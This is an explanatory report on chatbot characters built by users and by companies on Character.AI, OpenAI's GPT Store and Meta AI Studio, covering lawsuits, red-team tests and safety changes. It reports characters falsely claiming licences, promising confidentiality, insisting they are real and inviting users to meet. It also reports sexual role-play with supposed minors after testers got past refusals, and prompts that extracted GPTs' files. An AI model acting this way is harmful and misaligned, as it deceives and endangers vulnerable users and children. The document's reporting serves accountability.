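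In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) led nearly two dozen consumer and digital-rights groups in a broader complaint to the Commission, every state's attorney general and the state boards that license mental-health professionals. The groups accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine through characters that impersonated therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

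The promise of confidentiality may be the more harmful falsehood, because it encourages people to disclose things they would otherwise keep private. A real therapist has a duty to protect what patients say, but Character.AI's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts in a sale of the company, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

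The Meta characters reached a different audience, since anyone on Instagram could open one without installing a companion app. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports that therapy bots on Meta's service, like those on Character.AI, had told users they were qualified and licensed. The same false claim appeared on two platforms with different models and creators, which suggests a common cause. The likeliest is that the models were trained to stay in role. The Commission later opened a wider inquiry into companion chatbots.

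In January 2026, the Consumer Federation and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund published a test of five therapy characters on Character.AI. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026). Five characters are too few to show how common this is, but a character that turns a user against doctors can delay real treatment, a danger that a made-up diploma alone does not pose.

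### The Texas investigation

In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio had misled consumers by presenting chatbots as mental-health tools without proper medical training or oversight. Texas had not sued either company by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Character Flaw*.

Texas was asking about deception, so it matters how the companies themselves presented their products. A company that advertises therapy is easier to accuse of deception than one that runs an entertainment site where a user has published a therapist character. Pennsylvania chose a law under which that difference may matter less.

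### Pennsylvania's suit

The Pennsylvania Department of State and its Board of Medicine sued Character.AI in Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced the lawsuit four days later, calling it the first of its kind by an American governor. The lawsuit followed an investigation by a state task force on AI, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*.

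The state relies on section 422.38 of its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone to practise medicine, or "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a valid licence, and allows the board to ask a court to stop it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* reports the state's argument that using the title "psychiatrist" already amounts to holding oneself out as a doctor. The state accuses the company itself of practising medicine by allowing a character that claims to be a licensed doctor to talk to the public.

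The state has asked the court to order Character.AI to "cease and desist" from the unlawful practice of medicine, and to issue a preliminary injunction that would apply while the case continues. The act does not require proof that anyone was injured, so Pennsylvania can rely on a conversation with an investigator who needed no treatment. Megan Garcia would have had to show at trial that the app's design caused her son's death.

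It is less clear who was practising medicine. Emilie's creator chose the title, the model probably supplied the false licence number, and the company ran the service. The state sued only the company. *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, says this raises significant questions about how far a platform must stop users' characters from claiming to be professionals. The state has a good argument for suing only the company, since the creator never saw the conversation and could not have corrected the number.

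Character.AI declined to discuss the case but told Fierce Healthcare's *Pennsylvania sues Character.ai over AI chatbot* that its user-created characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". A notice in every chat reminds users that the character is not a real person and that they should treat its words as fiction. Other notices advise them not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, the company also argues that users given these warnings cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character said.

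That argument would be stronger against a user who sued for damages after following bad advice, but Pennsylvania doesn't have to produce such a user. The notices could still help the company argue that Emilie was like an actor who plays a doctor on television, who everyone watching knows is not practising medicine. Unlike a television doctor, though, Emilie responded to the user's own symptoms by mentioning depression and offering an assessment, and her description cast the user as her patient.

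A broad order could also restrict harmless fiction, such as a hospital drama in which a doctor mentions her training. The state's case is strongest against replies in which a character answers a sincere question about a real licence or offers to assess symptoms that the user presents as real. But the model often can't tell whether the user is sincere.

The case was still pending after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy pauses lawsuits, except those that governments bring to enforce public-safety and regulatory laws. The company's proposed court order kept that exception but did not specify whether it covered Pennsylvania's suit, according to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*. Two days later, a lawyer for a group of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy judge that the states were negotiating a settlement over claims including the impersonation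 of medical professionals, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Pennsylvania's attorney general belongs to the group, but the Department of State brought the suit, so a settlement with the attorneys general would not necessarily end it.

### Do users heed the disclaimers?

The evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect. The mother who read her daughter's "Mafia Husband" chats and the engineer who looked into Eliza both suspected at first that a human was typing. Neither had been chatting with the character themselves, and the mother may never have seen a notice, but their reactions show how convincing the text can be.

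Other evidence favours the company. The teenagers who complained on Discord that their villains kept turning good clearly knew they were writing fiction. Most users probably understand that they are talking to software.

But knowing that a character is a program may not protect users. Many of the adults in Zhang and colleagues' survey described a character as a friend or partner. A person can know that Emilie is a program and still believe her assessment, just as people trust a calculator without thinking it is human. The notice about professional advice addresses this risk more directly than the notice about fiction.

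The characters also contradict the disclaimers. The same disclaimer appears in every chat, whether the character is a dragon or a doctor, and users may stop noticing it. When asked directly, Emilie claimed to have a licence and gave a place and a number. Alston & Bird thinks disclaimers may be a weak defence when a character makes such specific claims.

Even if nearly everyone heeded a notice, many people would still be misled. If each user of the "licensed CBT therapist" exchanged 100 messages with it, its 46 million messages would represent 460,000 people. If 1% of them believed it was licensed, that would be 4,600 people.

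A platform could settle much of this by randomly varying the notice that users see, then asking them whether they think the character has a licence and whether they would follow its advice. Chai and Meta have run randomised tests on live users to measure engagement, so platforms are able to run this kind of experiment.

In May 2026, New York's Senate passed a bill that would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. The bill, which still needed the Assembly's approval, would allow penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

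## OpenAI's GPT Store

OpenAI forbids users from building a chatbot that claims to hold a professional licence, even with a disclaimer. The rule covers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose. Many users published theirs in OpenAI's GPT Store. Most are assistants for tasks such as writing or programming, so the store is an example of the public customising a general assistant under one company's rules. Some builders broke those rules within days, but the documented harm is much less severe than on companion apps.

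### How a custom GPT is built

Building a GPT requires no code. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the builder chooses a name, a description and a few sample questions, which users see. The builder also writes instructions that set the GPT's task, tone and limits in every conversation, and can upload up to 20 files as reference material. Built-in tools can search the web or generate images, and "actions" connect the GPT to an outside service.

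Ms Harrow could be built as a custom GPT. Her two lines would go into the instructions, the school timetable would be an uploaded file, and an action could check whether the bus really broke down.

Builders do not change the model itself. A custom GPT runs on the same models as ordinary ChatGPT, whereas Chai and Character.AI fine-tuned models on their users' chats. When OpenAI retires a model, it switches GPTs to a similar one, so a GPT's behaviour can change even if its builder edits nothing. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* also states that builders cannot read users' conversations and that GPTs do not use memories from earlier chats.

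### The rules and the review

OpenAI published its first detailed rules for GPTs on 10 January 2024, the day the store opened. The rules banned GPTs aimed at "fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities", as Bai (2024) notes in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. They also barred builders from targeting children under 13 or misrepresenting a GPT's purpose. Penalties ranged from a warning to exclusion from the store and its payments. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI promised to pay American builders according to how much people engaged with their GPTs, which gave builders some of the same incentive that companion apps have to keep users engaged.

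OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, apply to all its services. They ban impersonation, the promotion of self-harm and sexual role-play involving minors. Tools may not give tailored advice that requires a licence without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and builders may not imply that the AI has professional credentials. Emilie's claim to be a licensed psychiatrist would break the rule on credentials whether or not the user believed it. The policies no longer contain a clause on romantic companionship.

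The model still gives professional advice despite the restriction. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT continued to draft contracts on request after an earlier revision in October 2025, which was mostly a change in wording.

At launch, OpenAI said that people and software would review GPTs and that users could report them. Its later guide, *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, describes automatic checks before publication. A builder whose GPT fails can change it, keep it private or, in some cases, appeal. Builders may also have to verify their identity through billing details or ownership of a website, which makes them easier to trace but doesn't verify their expertise.

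### Girlfriends within two days

Users broke OpenAI's ban on romantic companions within two days of the store's opening. The Decoder listed "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart" among the GPTs available there. OpenAI told Al-Sibai, a reporter at Futurism, that it removed GPTs that violated its policies "as we see them" and was working to make enforcement more robust. She still found many such GPTs in a quick look through the store.

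These GPTs were easy to find because their builders advertised them openly. Later in 2024, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* found several by searching for "girlfriend". A year after the launch, *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) reported that the same search still returned romantic companions.

A romantic GPT is not necessarily harmful. Rodriguez and colleagues note that a ban on romance reflects a platform's own choices rather than a universal ethical principle. The continued presence of these GPTs in the store is better evidence of weak enforcement than of harm to users.

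### How many GPTs broke the rules

The largest study found few misused GPTs in the store. Shen, Shen and colleagues built *GPTracker*, a system that collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months. They used a language model and human reviewers to identify 2,051 misused GPTs across ten forbidden uses, or about 1 in 370. The true share could be higher, because the system recorded only 28,464 conversations, which could cover at most 4% of the GPTs.

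Rodriguez and colleagues found violations in 58.7% of a much smaller sample. They searched the store for words associated with romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and tested 782 of the GPTs that came up. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to write five direct requests that might lead to a violation, based on each GPT's title and description, and to judge the replies against a more detailed version of OpenAI's rules. A GPT failed if any of its five replies broke those rules.

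The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones, and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The romantic figure is high partly because the researchers used "girlfriend" as a search word when choosing their sample. They also applied a broader rule than OpenAI's, which banned GPTs "dedicated to" romance. Their test could fail a relationship adviser for agreeing to a single romantic role-play.

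The automated judge agreed with a human on 97.5% of 40 test replies, which means it made one mistake. Small errors add up when one bad reply is enough to fail. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable replies, a GPT that gave five acceptable replies would still fail with probability

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 12%

Only 7.4% of cybersecurity GPTs failed, so the judge's false-alarm rate was probably lower than that, at least for those GPTs. Such errors cannot explain the much higher failure rates in the other two groups.

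The team had also planned to test requests framed as fiction or role-play, but dropped them because three human annotators agreed in their ratings of the replies barely more often than chance. This is a serious obstacle to using such tests on Character.AI, where most conversations are role-play.

The two studies' results are compatible. *GPTracker* looked for misuse across the whole store, while Rodriguez and colleagues looked where violations were likely and counted relatively mild ones, such as writing a student's essay. Neither figure measures the share of all GPTs that would break a rule under a thorough test.

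Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI, which thanked them five days later and asked them to report each GPT through a public form. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared from the store, including one that gave sexual guidance to teenagers. Writing the prompts and judging the replies had cost the researchers $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per GPT. At that rate, OpenAI could easily have afforded to test all 3 million GPTs that users had created by the store's launch, for about $39,000 plus the cost of generating their replies.

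### Did customisation make ChatGPT worse?

Rodriguez and colleagues then sent the same requests to ChatGPT without any builder's instructions. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets, once with GPT-4 and once with GPT-4o.

| Who broke the rules | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Both the custom GPT and plain ChatGPT | 348 | 348 |
| Neither | 292 | 290 |
| Only the custom GPT | 34 | 34 |
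| Only plain ChatGPT | 14 | 16 |

The custom GPTs failed on 382 sets (55.5%) and plain ChatGPT with GPT-4 failed on 362 (52.6%), so customisation added about three percentage points. The difference is small but probably real. Only the custom GPT failed on 34 sets and only plain ChatGPT failed on 14, a split that would be rare if both were equally likely to fail. Most violations came from the underlying model's tendency to comply with user requests. One popular GPT, which its builder advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request.

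But the comparison probably understates the builder's influence. The researchers tailored each request to a GPT's title and description, so plain ChatGPT received requests that reflected part of the persona. Someone who opens ordinary ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to ask it to be his girlfriend, but he might ask a GPT called "Virtual Sweetheart." The pass-or-fail score also counted a single affectionate reply the same as a sustained romance, although several romantic GPTs adopted explicit personas and used highly emotional language that plain ChatGPT did not. Some also linked to outside services that offered similar chatbots.

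The result may not hold for today's GPTs either, since OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by February 2026. If most violations come from the model, replacing it could change how thousands of GPTs behave even if their instructions stay the same.

### Medical advice and private data

In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) found 6,233 medical GPTs in January 2026 and tested 1,500 of them, including the 1,000 most used. They asked each GPT about the same clinical case five times. Between 25% and 30% of the GPTs scored below 0.8 for factual accuracy on an automated measure. The GPTs scored 0.92 overall, compared with 0.65 for the best of ten open-source medical models. A single case cannot establish how safe a GPT is. The study also did not compare the GPTs with plain ChatGPT, so it does not show whether builders made the answers worse.

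The researchers also gave each GPT a risk score based on its name, description and sample questions, and classified 49.8% as violating OpenAI's rules. This figure is weaker evidence than the test of the GPTs' replies. They set the threshold with a method that sorts data into groups, which will find a dividing line even when GPTs differ only by degree. A name such as "Instant Diagnosis AI" may well mislead patients, but the score does not measure whether any patients were misled.

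Actions create a different danger because they can send what a user types to a company that OpenAI does not audit. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 actions and found that nearly half collected at least five items of data. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. OpenAI requires a valid privacy-policy link for every public action, but Ogundoyin and colleagues found no accessible policy for 57% of the 170 medical GPTs that used actions.

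Files that builders upload can also leak. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, cite earlier studies in which hostile prompts made GPTs reveal the files' contents. Some builders wrote defences against leaks into their GPTs' instructions, and *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) set out to test whether those defences worked. Such leaks mainly harm the builder or anyone whose private information is in the files.

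### Why the documented harm is less severe

Allegations against companion apps involve suicide, self-harm and sexual conversations with children. The documented problems with custom GPTs are mostly prohibited content, unreliable advice and poor data protection. The lawsuits against OpenAI over users' deaths concern ordinary ChatGPT.

OpenAI's written rules probably don't explain much of this difference, because OpenAI poorly enforced its ban on romantic companions, the rule closest to the harms alleged against Character.AI. The product's design may explain more. A GPT that keeps no memory between conversations is a less convincing partner than a character with pinned memories, although a user can return to the same long chat.

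Differences in use are a stronger explanation. People mostly go to the store for help with a task, and at launch it was open only to subscribers, who paid at least $20 a month according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling to keep a lid on all*. That probably kept many children out at first. Even medical GPTs, which are likely to attract people in distress, had modest audiences. Ogundoyin and colleagues estimate, based largely on conversation counts, that all 6,233 together had at most 11.4 million interactions. The "Psychologist" character on Character.AI alone had about 17 times as many. The two sites may count differently, but even at an average of 17 messages per GPT conversation, the whole medical category would only just match that character. With so much less use, rare and severe harm would be less likely to appear.

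Rodriguez and colleagues sent each GPT five direct requests, whereas the ParentsTogether testers posed as children and talked to some characters for over an hour. Five requests cannot reveal an attachment that grows over months, and Rodriguez and colleagues warn that long conversations may expose problems their method missed. The lack of documented injuries is therefore only weak evidence that romantic GPTs were safe for people who used them as companions.

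### The closure of the store

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. By August 2026, people with personal accounts, including paying subscribers, could no longer create or publish them, according to *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's community forum. Most customers on the Enterprise plan lost the ability to create them on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Their existing GPTs are due to stop working on 11 December 2026, or in February 2027 for some government and other exempted workspaces. Personal accounts are also part of the transition, on terms that vary by account.

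OpenAI presents the closure as a move to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, files and connected apps. It does not describe the closure as a response to safety problems.

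## Meta AI Studio

Meta opened AI Studio, its tool for creating chatbot characters, to users in the United States on 29 July 2024. It placed user-created characters inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where people already talked to their friends, rather than in a separate store like OpenAI's. Meta also wrote characters of its own and offered a general assistant, Meta AI, built on the same technology. Journalists later found some of the same failures in all three, so the case allows a rough comparison between characters written by users and those written by Meta.

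### How Meta built and reviewed characters

According to Meta (2024), creators started from a template or from scratch, then set the character's name, personality, tone, picture and tagline. They could keep the character private, share it with friends and followers, or make it public. RouteNote's *Create your own AI persona in Instagram* adds that Meta generated the character from a plain-text description, so Meta's software may have filled in part of the persona. Meta's launch examples were harmless, including a chef's guide to eating like a local and a dog that offered affirmations. Influencers could also publish AI versions of themselves to answer fans' messages, and Meta labelled those replies.

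The launch announcement mentioned "policies and protections" without describing them. Meta screened new characters with automatic checks and human reviewers, but it approved some that a careful review would probably have rejected. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) examined user-created characters that Meta had approved and recommended as "popular". One, presented as a 12-year-old boy, promised an adult man to hide their relationship from his parents.

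In February 2025, the newspaper sent Meta transcripts of chats with a sexualised schoolgirl character. The character was still online two months later. At the time, Meta let adults role-play romantically with characters who described themselves as high-school aged, so a reviewer who followed the rules may have had no grounds to reject some of these characters.

### Tests with accounts registered to 13-year-olds

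The Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months, starting in January 2025. Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It routinely worked the user's age into the story. Meta AI often refused or suggested a more innocent scene, but the testers could regularly get past this. User-created characters also engaged in sexual conversations with testers posing as minors, and characters with an openly sexual theme tried to steer the chat toward sex themselves.

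Meta paid actors up to seven figures to let Meta AI speak in their voices. The chatbot used the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a sexual scene with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Meta's contracts with the actors restricted such use, according to Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025).

People familiar with the decision told the Journal that Meta had deliberately loosened its rules. Its chatbot had held up well in a 2023 contest to make AI systems misbehave, but it was duller than its rivals. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unhappy with the team's caution. Meta went on to exempt romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give adults access to sexualised underage characters and give children access to chatbots that would engage in sexual role-play. A Meta spokesman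 denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, and its spokesman described the use they depicted as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The tests do not show how often children had such conversations, because the reporters were looking for failures and published no rate. But the results are harder to blame on hours of manipulation, because a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even if a user claimed to be 13.

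Employees also told the Journal that Zuckerberg had agreed in late 2024 to bar registered teenagers from user-created characters. The ban would cover even harmless characters such as a cooking coach, while Meta AI, the company's own assistant, stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over despite being capable of sexual role-play. It is unclear when the ban took effect. In the days after the Journal's article, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that minors' accounts got an error message where AI Studio had been.

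After the Journal presented its findings, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. Meta also sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Some underage user-created characters began to call themselves "ageless", though not consistently. In later tests, Meta AI still often took part in sexual scenes when the user claimed to be underage. A limit based on registered age does little to protect a child who signed up with a false birthday.

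### What the internal standards allowed

In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The standards covered Meta AI and the other chatbots on Meta's apps, so they could affect the replies of any character, including those that users created.

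The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They could praise a child's attractiveness, with an eight-year-old in one example, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Its examples of acceptable dialogue included romantic role-play with a minor. The document did not describe these replies as ideal, but a contractor who used it to judge them would have had no reason to mark them as failures, and the model would have been less likely to learn to avoid them.

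Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Several departments had approved the text that Stone called erroneous. Senator Edward Markey's office cited the late revision in a letter as evidence that Meta had "no regard for child safety".

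Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and the company declined to share the updated document. The version Reuters saw let Meta AI write arguments that demeaned people because of their race, and it allowed false stories about real people if the chatbot added that they were untrue. It barred definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend", but allowed a chatbot to tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with quartz crystals. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the document contained no rule against chatbots claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting.

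### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Both of those gaps are relevant to the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta. Billie was a variant of an earlier character Meta had developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The character repeatedly assured him that she was real, invited him to her apartment in New York City and gave him an address.

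In March 2025, Wongbandue packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train to meet the chatbot persona he had been messaging. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. His family gave Reuters transcripts of the chats. His daughter Julie said she could understand a company trying to hold a user's attention, but that for a bot to say "Come visit me" was "insane".

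Meta declined to comment on the death. It did not explain why it allowed chatbots to claim to be real or start romantic conversations, and said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Chats began with a disclaimer that information might be inaccurate, but that is inadequate for a confused man who asks whether the woman he is talking to is real.

Wongbandue died from a fall on a journey he made because a chatbot had invited him, though his cognitive problems may have made him easier to mislead. The causal link is more direct than in the Belgian case, where the man's distress began long before he used the app. Responsibility for the character is also clearer, since Meta created it, ran the model and owned the app.

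### Imitations of celebrities

Later that August, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reported on dozens of characters that imitated stars such as Scarlett Johansson and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Taylor Swift.

Over several weeks of tests, the characters often insisted that they were the real celebrities, made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet. The employee's Swift characters suggested meeting at the singer's home in Nashville and on her tour bus. Some characters generated intimate pictures of the adults they imitated. A user-created imitation of a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

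Stone said Meta's tools should not have created intimate images of the adult celebrities or any pictures of the child celebrities. The company prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters that it had labelled as parodies. Some of the characters had no such label. Meta deleted about a dozen characters, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the article appeared.

The employee was a product leader in Meta's generative AI division. She had also made a character imitating the racing driver Lewis Hamilton and fictional characters with sexual themes. Stone said she had created them for product testing, but together they had more than 10 million interactions. She published characters that flirted with strangers under a real person's name even though she helped lead the product, which suggests that creators' inexperience does not fully explain the problem.

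Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the celebrity characters would qualify for the exceptions to California's law on commercial use of a person's likeness. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, was more worried about stalkers, some of whom might become attached to a chatbot that claims to be the star.

### Failures that occurred whoever wrote the character

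| Failure | Written by Meta or its employee | Written by users |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play with a supposed minor | Meta AI | Characters in The Wall Street Journal's tests |
| Claiming to be a real person | Big sis Billie | Celebrity imitations |
| Inviting the user to meet | Big sis Billie, the Taylor Swift characters | Celebrity imitations |
| Imitating a celebrity without permission | Taylor Swift, Lewis Hamilton | Many of the dozens that Reuters found |
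| Posing as a child in a romantic or sexual story | No example in the Journal's account | The 12-year-old boy, the schoolgirl |

The first four failures could have happened without any text from a user. State attorneys general had already noted in a May 2025 letter to Meta that the company had created some of the personas itself (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested the assistant and its companion modes and found that the safety systems in all of them failed vulnerable teenagers. It also found that the chatbots regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real.

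The table cannot show whether user-created characters failed more often, because neither news organisation sent the same messages to matched characters or counted the results. Meta AI is also an assistant without the backstory of a typical character. The Journal's descriptions suggest that the creator's text had an effect. Meta AI often resisted before taking part in a sexual scene, while the overtly sexual user-created characters tried to start one. Creators also supplied the childlike identities in the last row, though Meta approved and recommended some of those characters.

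### Internal messages and the New Mexico trial

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over sexual material and propositions that he said reached children on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal Meta messages about AI characters, taken from a filing that became public on 26 January 2026. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create underage romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because they sexualised minors.

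The evidence on Zuckerberg's position is mixed. In a February 2024 message, an employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. Reuters notes that the documents cited in the filing include nothing written by Zuckerberg.

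Torrez argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had refused to impose reasonable limits. Stone accused him of "cherry-picking" and cited the February message as evidence that Zuckerberg had supported restrictions. Even on Meta's reading, the company had not fully carried out Zuckerberg's instruction. More than a year later, the Journal found that adults could still engage in romantic role-play with characters who claimed to be in high school.

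The trial opened on 9 February 2026. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company "did not deceive anyone" and had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Meta lost in late March, and the court ordered it to pay $375 million. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) reports that the state had sought $5,000 for each of about 221,000 teenagers, or roughly $1.1 billion.

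The arguments that Expansión describes concerned sexual abuse, trafficking and recommendation algorithms that put adults in contact with teenagers, so the verdict is weak evidence about AI Studio. The case did, however, make Meta's internal debate about its characters public.

### Restrictions on teenagers and the end of new characters

After the reports of August 2025, Meta promised to update its chatbots to avoid sexual role-play with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. By October, teenagers could use only a limited group of characters on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also announced controls that would let parents block individual characters, turn off all one-on-one chats with characters and see which topics their children discussed.

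Meta reportedly based its chatbots' replies to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and over. In April 2026, the company said that the Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade body, had not worked on or endorsed the settings. Meta added that moderating its apps was not the same as rating films.

On 23 January 2026, before the promised controls were ready, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters worldwide. The suspension applied to anyone who had given a teenager's birthday and to self-declared adults whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Meta said it was building a new version of the characters. Expansión noted that the move coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial. In April, Meta moved ahead with letting parents see what their children talked about with its AI.

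The suspension covered teenagers' access to characters made by Meta as well as those made by users. This fit the evidence better than the earlier ban, which covered only user-created characters. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, which Meta said had age-appropriate protections. The assistant was the chatbot in the Journal's clearest examples of sexual role-play with accounts registered to children, and teenagers' safety when using it depended on whether Meta's changes to it worked.

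On 10 August 2026, Meta stopped everyone from creating characters in AI Studio or editing existing ones. It said it was focusing on products built with Muse Spark, its newer model, and did not cite safety. Existing characters remain active, and Meta is moving them to its latest model infrastructure. If the new model changes a character's behaviour, as can happen with custom GPTs, the character's creator can no longer correct the behaviour by editing the text.

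## Character.AI's safety changes, the Kentucky lawsuit and the bankruptcy

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, two months before Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters. The ban followed a year of smaller changes, including crisis messages, a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, alleging that the platform still endangered children. The company filed for bankruptcy that October and put the platform up for sale.

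### Warnings and crisis messages

Character.AI announced its first major safety changes in October 2024, as Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. It reworded the notice in each chat to remind users that the character was not a real person, and it began notifying users after an hour of chatting. It also added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention helpline when they typed certain phrases about self-harm or suicide. Two months later, it added more notices to characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor".

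These measures change the interface but not the character's replies. The disclaimer is fixed text. The pop-up depends on a program that checks what the user types, and showing a helpline does not by itself make the character drop its role. If the pop-up had existed when Sewell Setzer was using the app, his open statements about suicide would probably have triggered it, but his last messages, about coming home, probably would not have.

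Users still encountered self-harm material after Character.AI added the pop-up. The 642 user reports that the company confirmed to eSafety cannot show whether the pop-up helped, because they do not count the people who saw a helpline or called one.

Characters made false promises despite the disclaimers. When consumer groups tested therapy characters on the site, one told the user that anything shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). State attorneys general later cited the promise when Character.AI tried to sell its users' chats.

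### A model for teenagers and reports for parents

In December 2024, the month two Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for under-18s, designed to avoid romantic and suggestive replies. The company also added stricter filters for both the user's messages and the character's. Such a filter typically scores each message for a category such as sexual content and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold for teenagers catches more sexual messages but also blocks more innocent ones, such as a first kiss in a school story.

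An account's registered age determined which model it used, so a child with a false birthday still got the adult one.

The best evidence on the teenage model comes from a test that ParentsTogether Action published nine months later. Its testers used accounts for invented children and logged 669 harmful replies. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) attributes a test with the same count to New York's attorney general, but the figure appears to be ParentsTogether's. The testers did not send the same messages from adult accounts, so the teenage model may have been safer than the adult one. But it repeatedly produced the romantic and sexual replies that the company had designed it to avoid.

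In March 2025, Character.AI began offering parents a weekly email with their teenager's average daily time on the site, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each. The teenager had to add the parent's address, and the email did not include any conversations. From such an email, Garcia would have learned that her son spent hours with a character called Daenerys, which might have prompted a question, but not that he had told the character about suicidal thoughts. The email also would not have revealed the Rey character's advice about antidepressants in ParentsTogether's test.

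### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s the following month. Before the removal, it limited their chats to two hours a day and then reduced the limit. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'.

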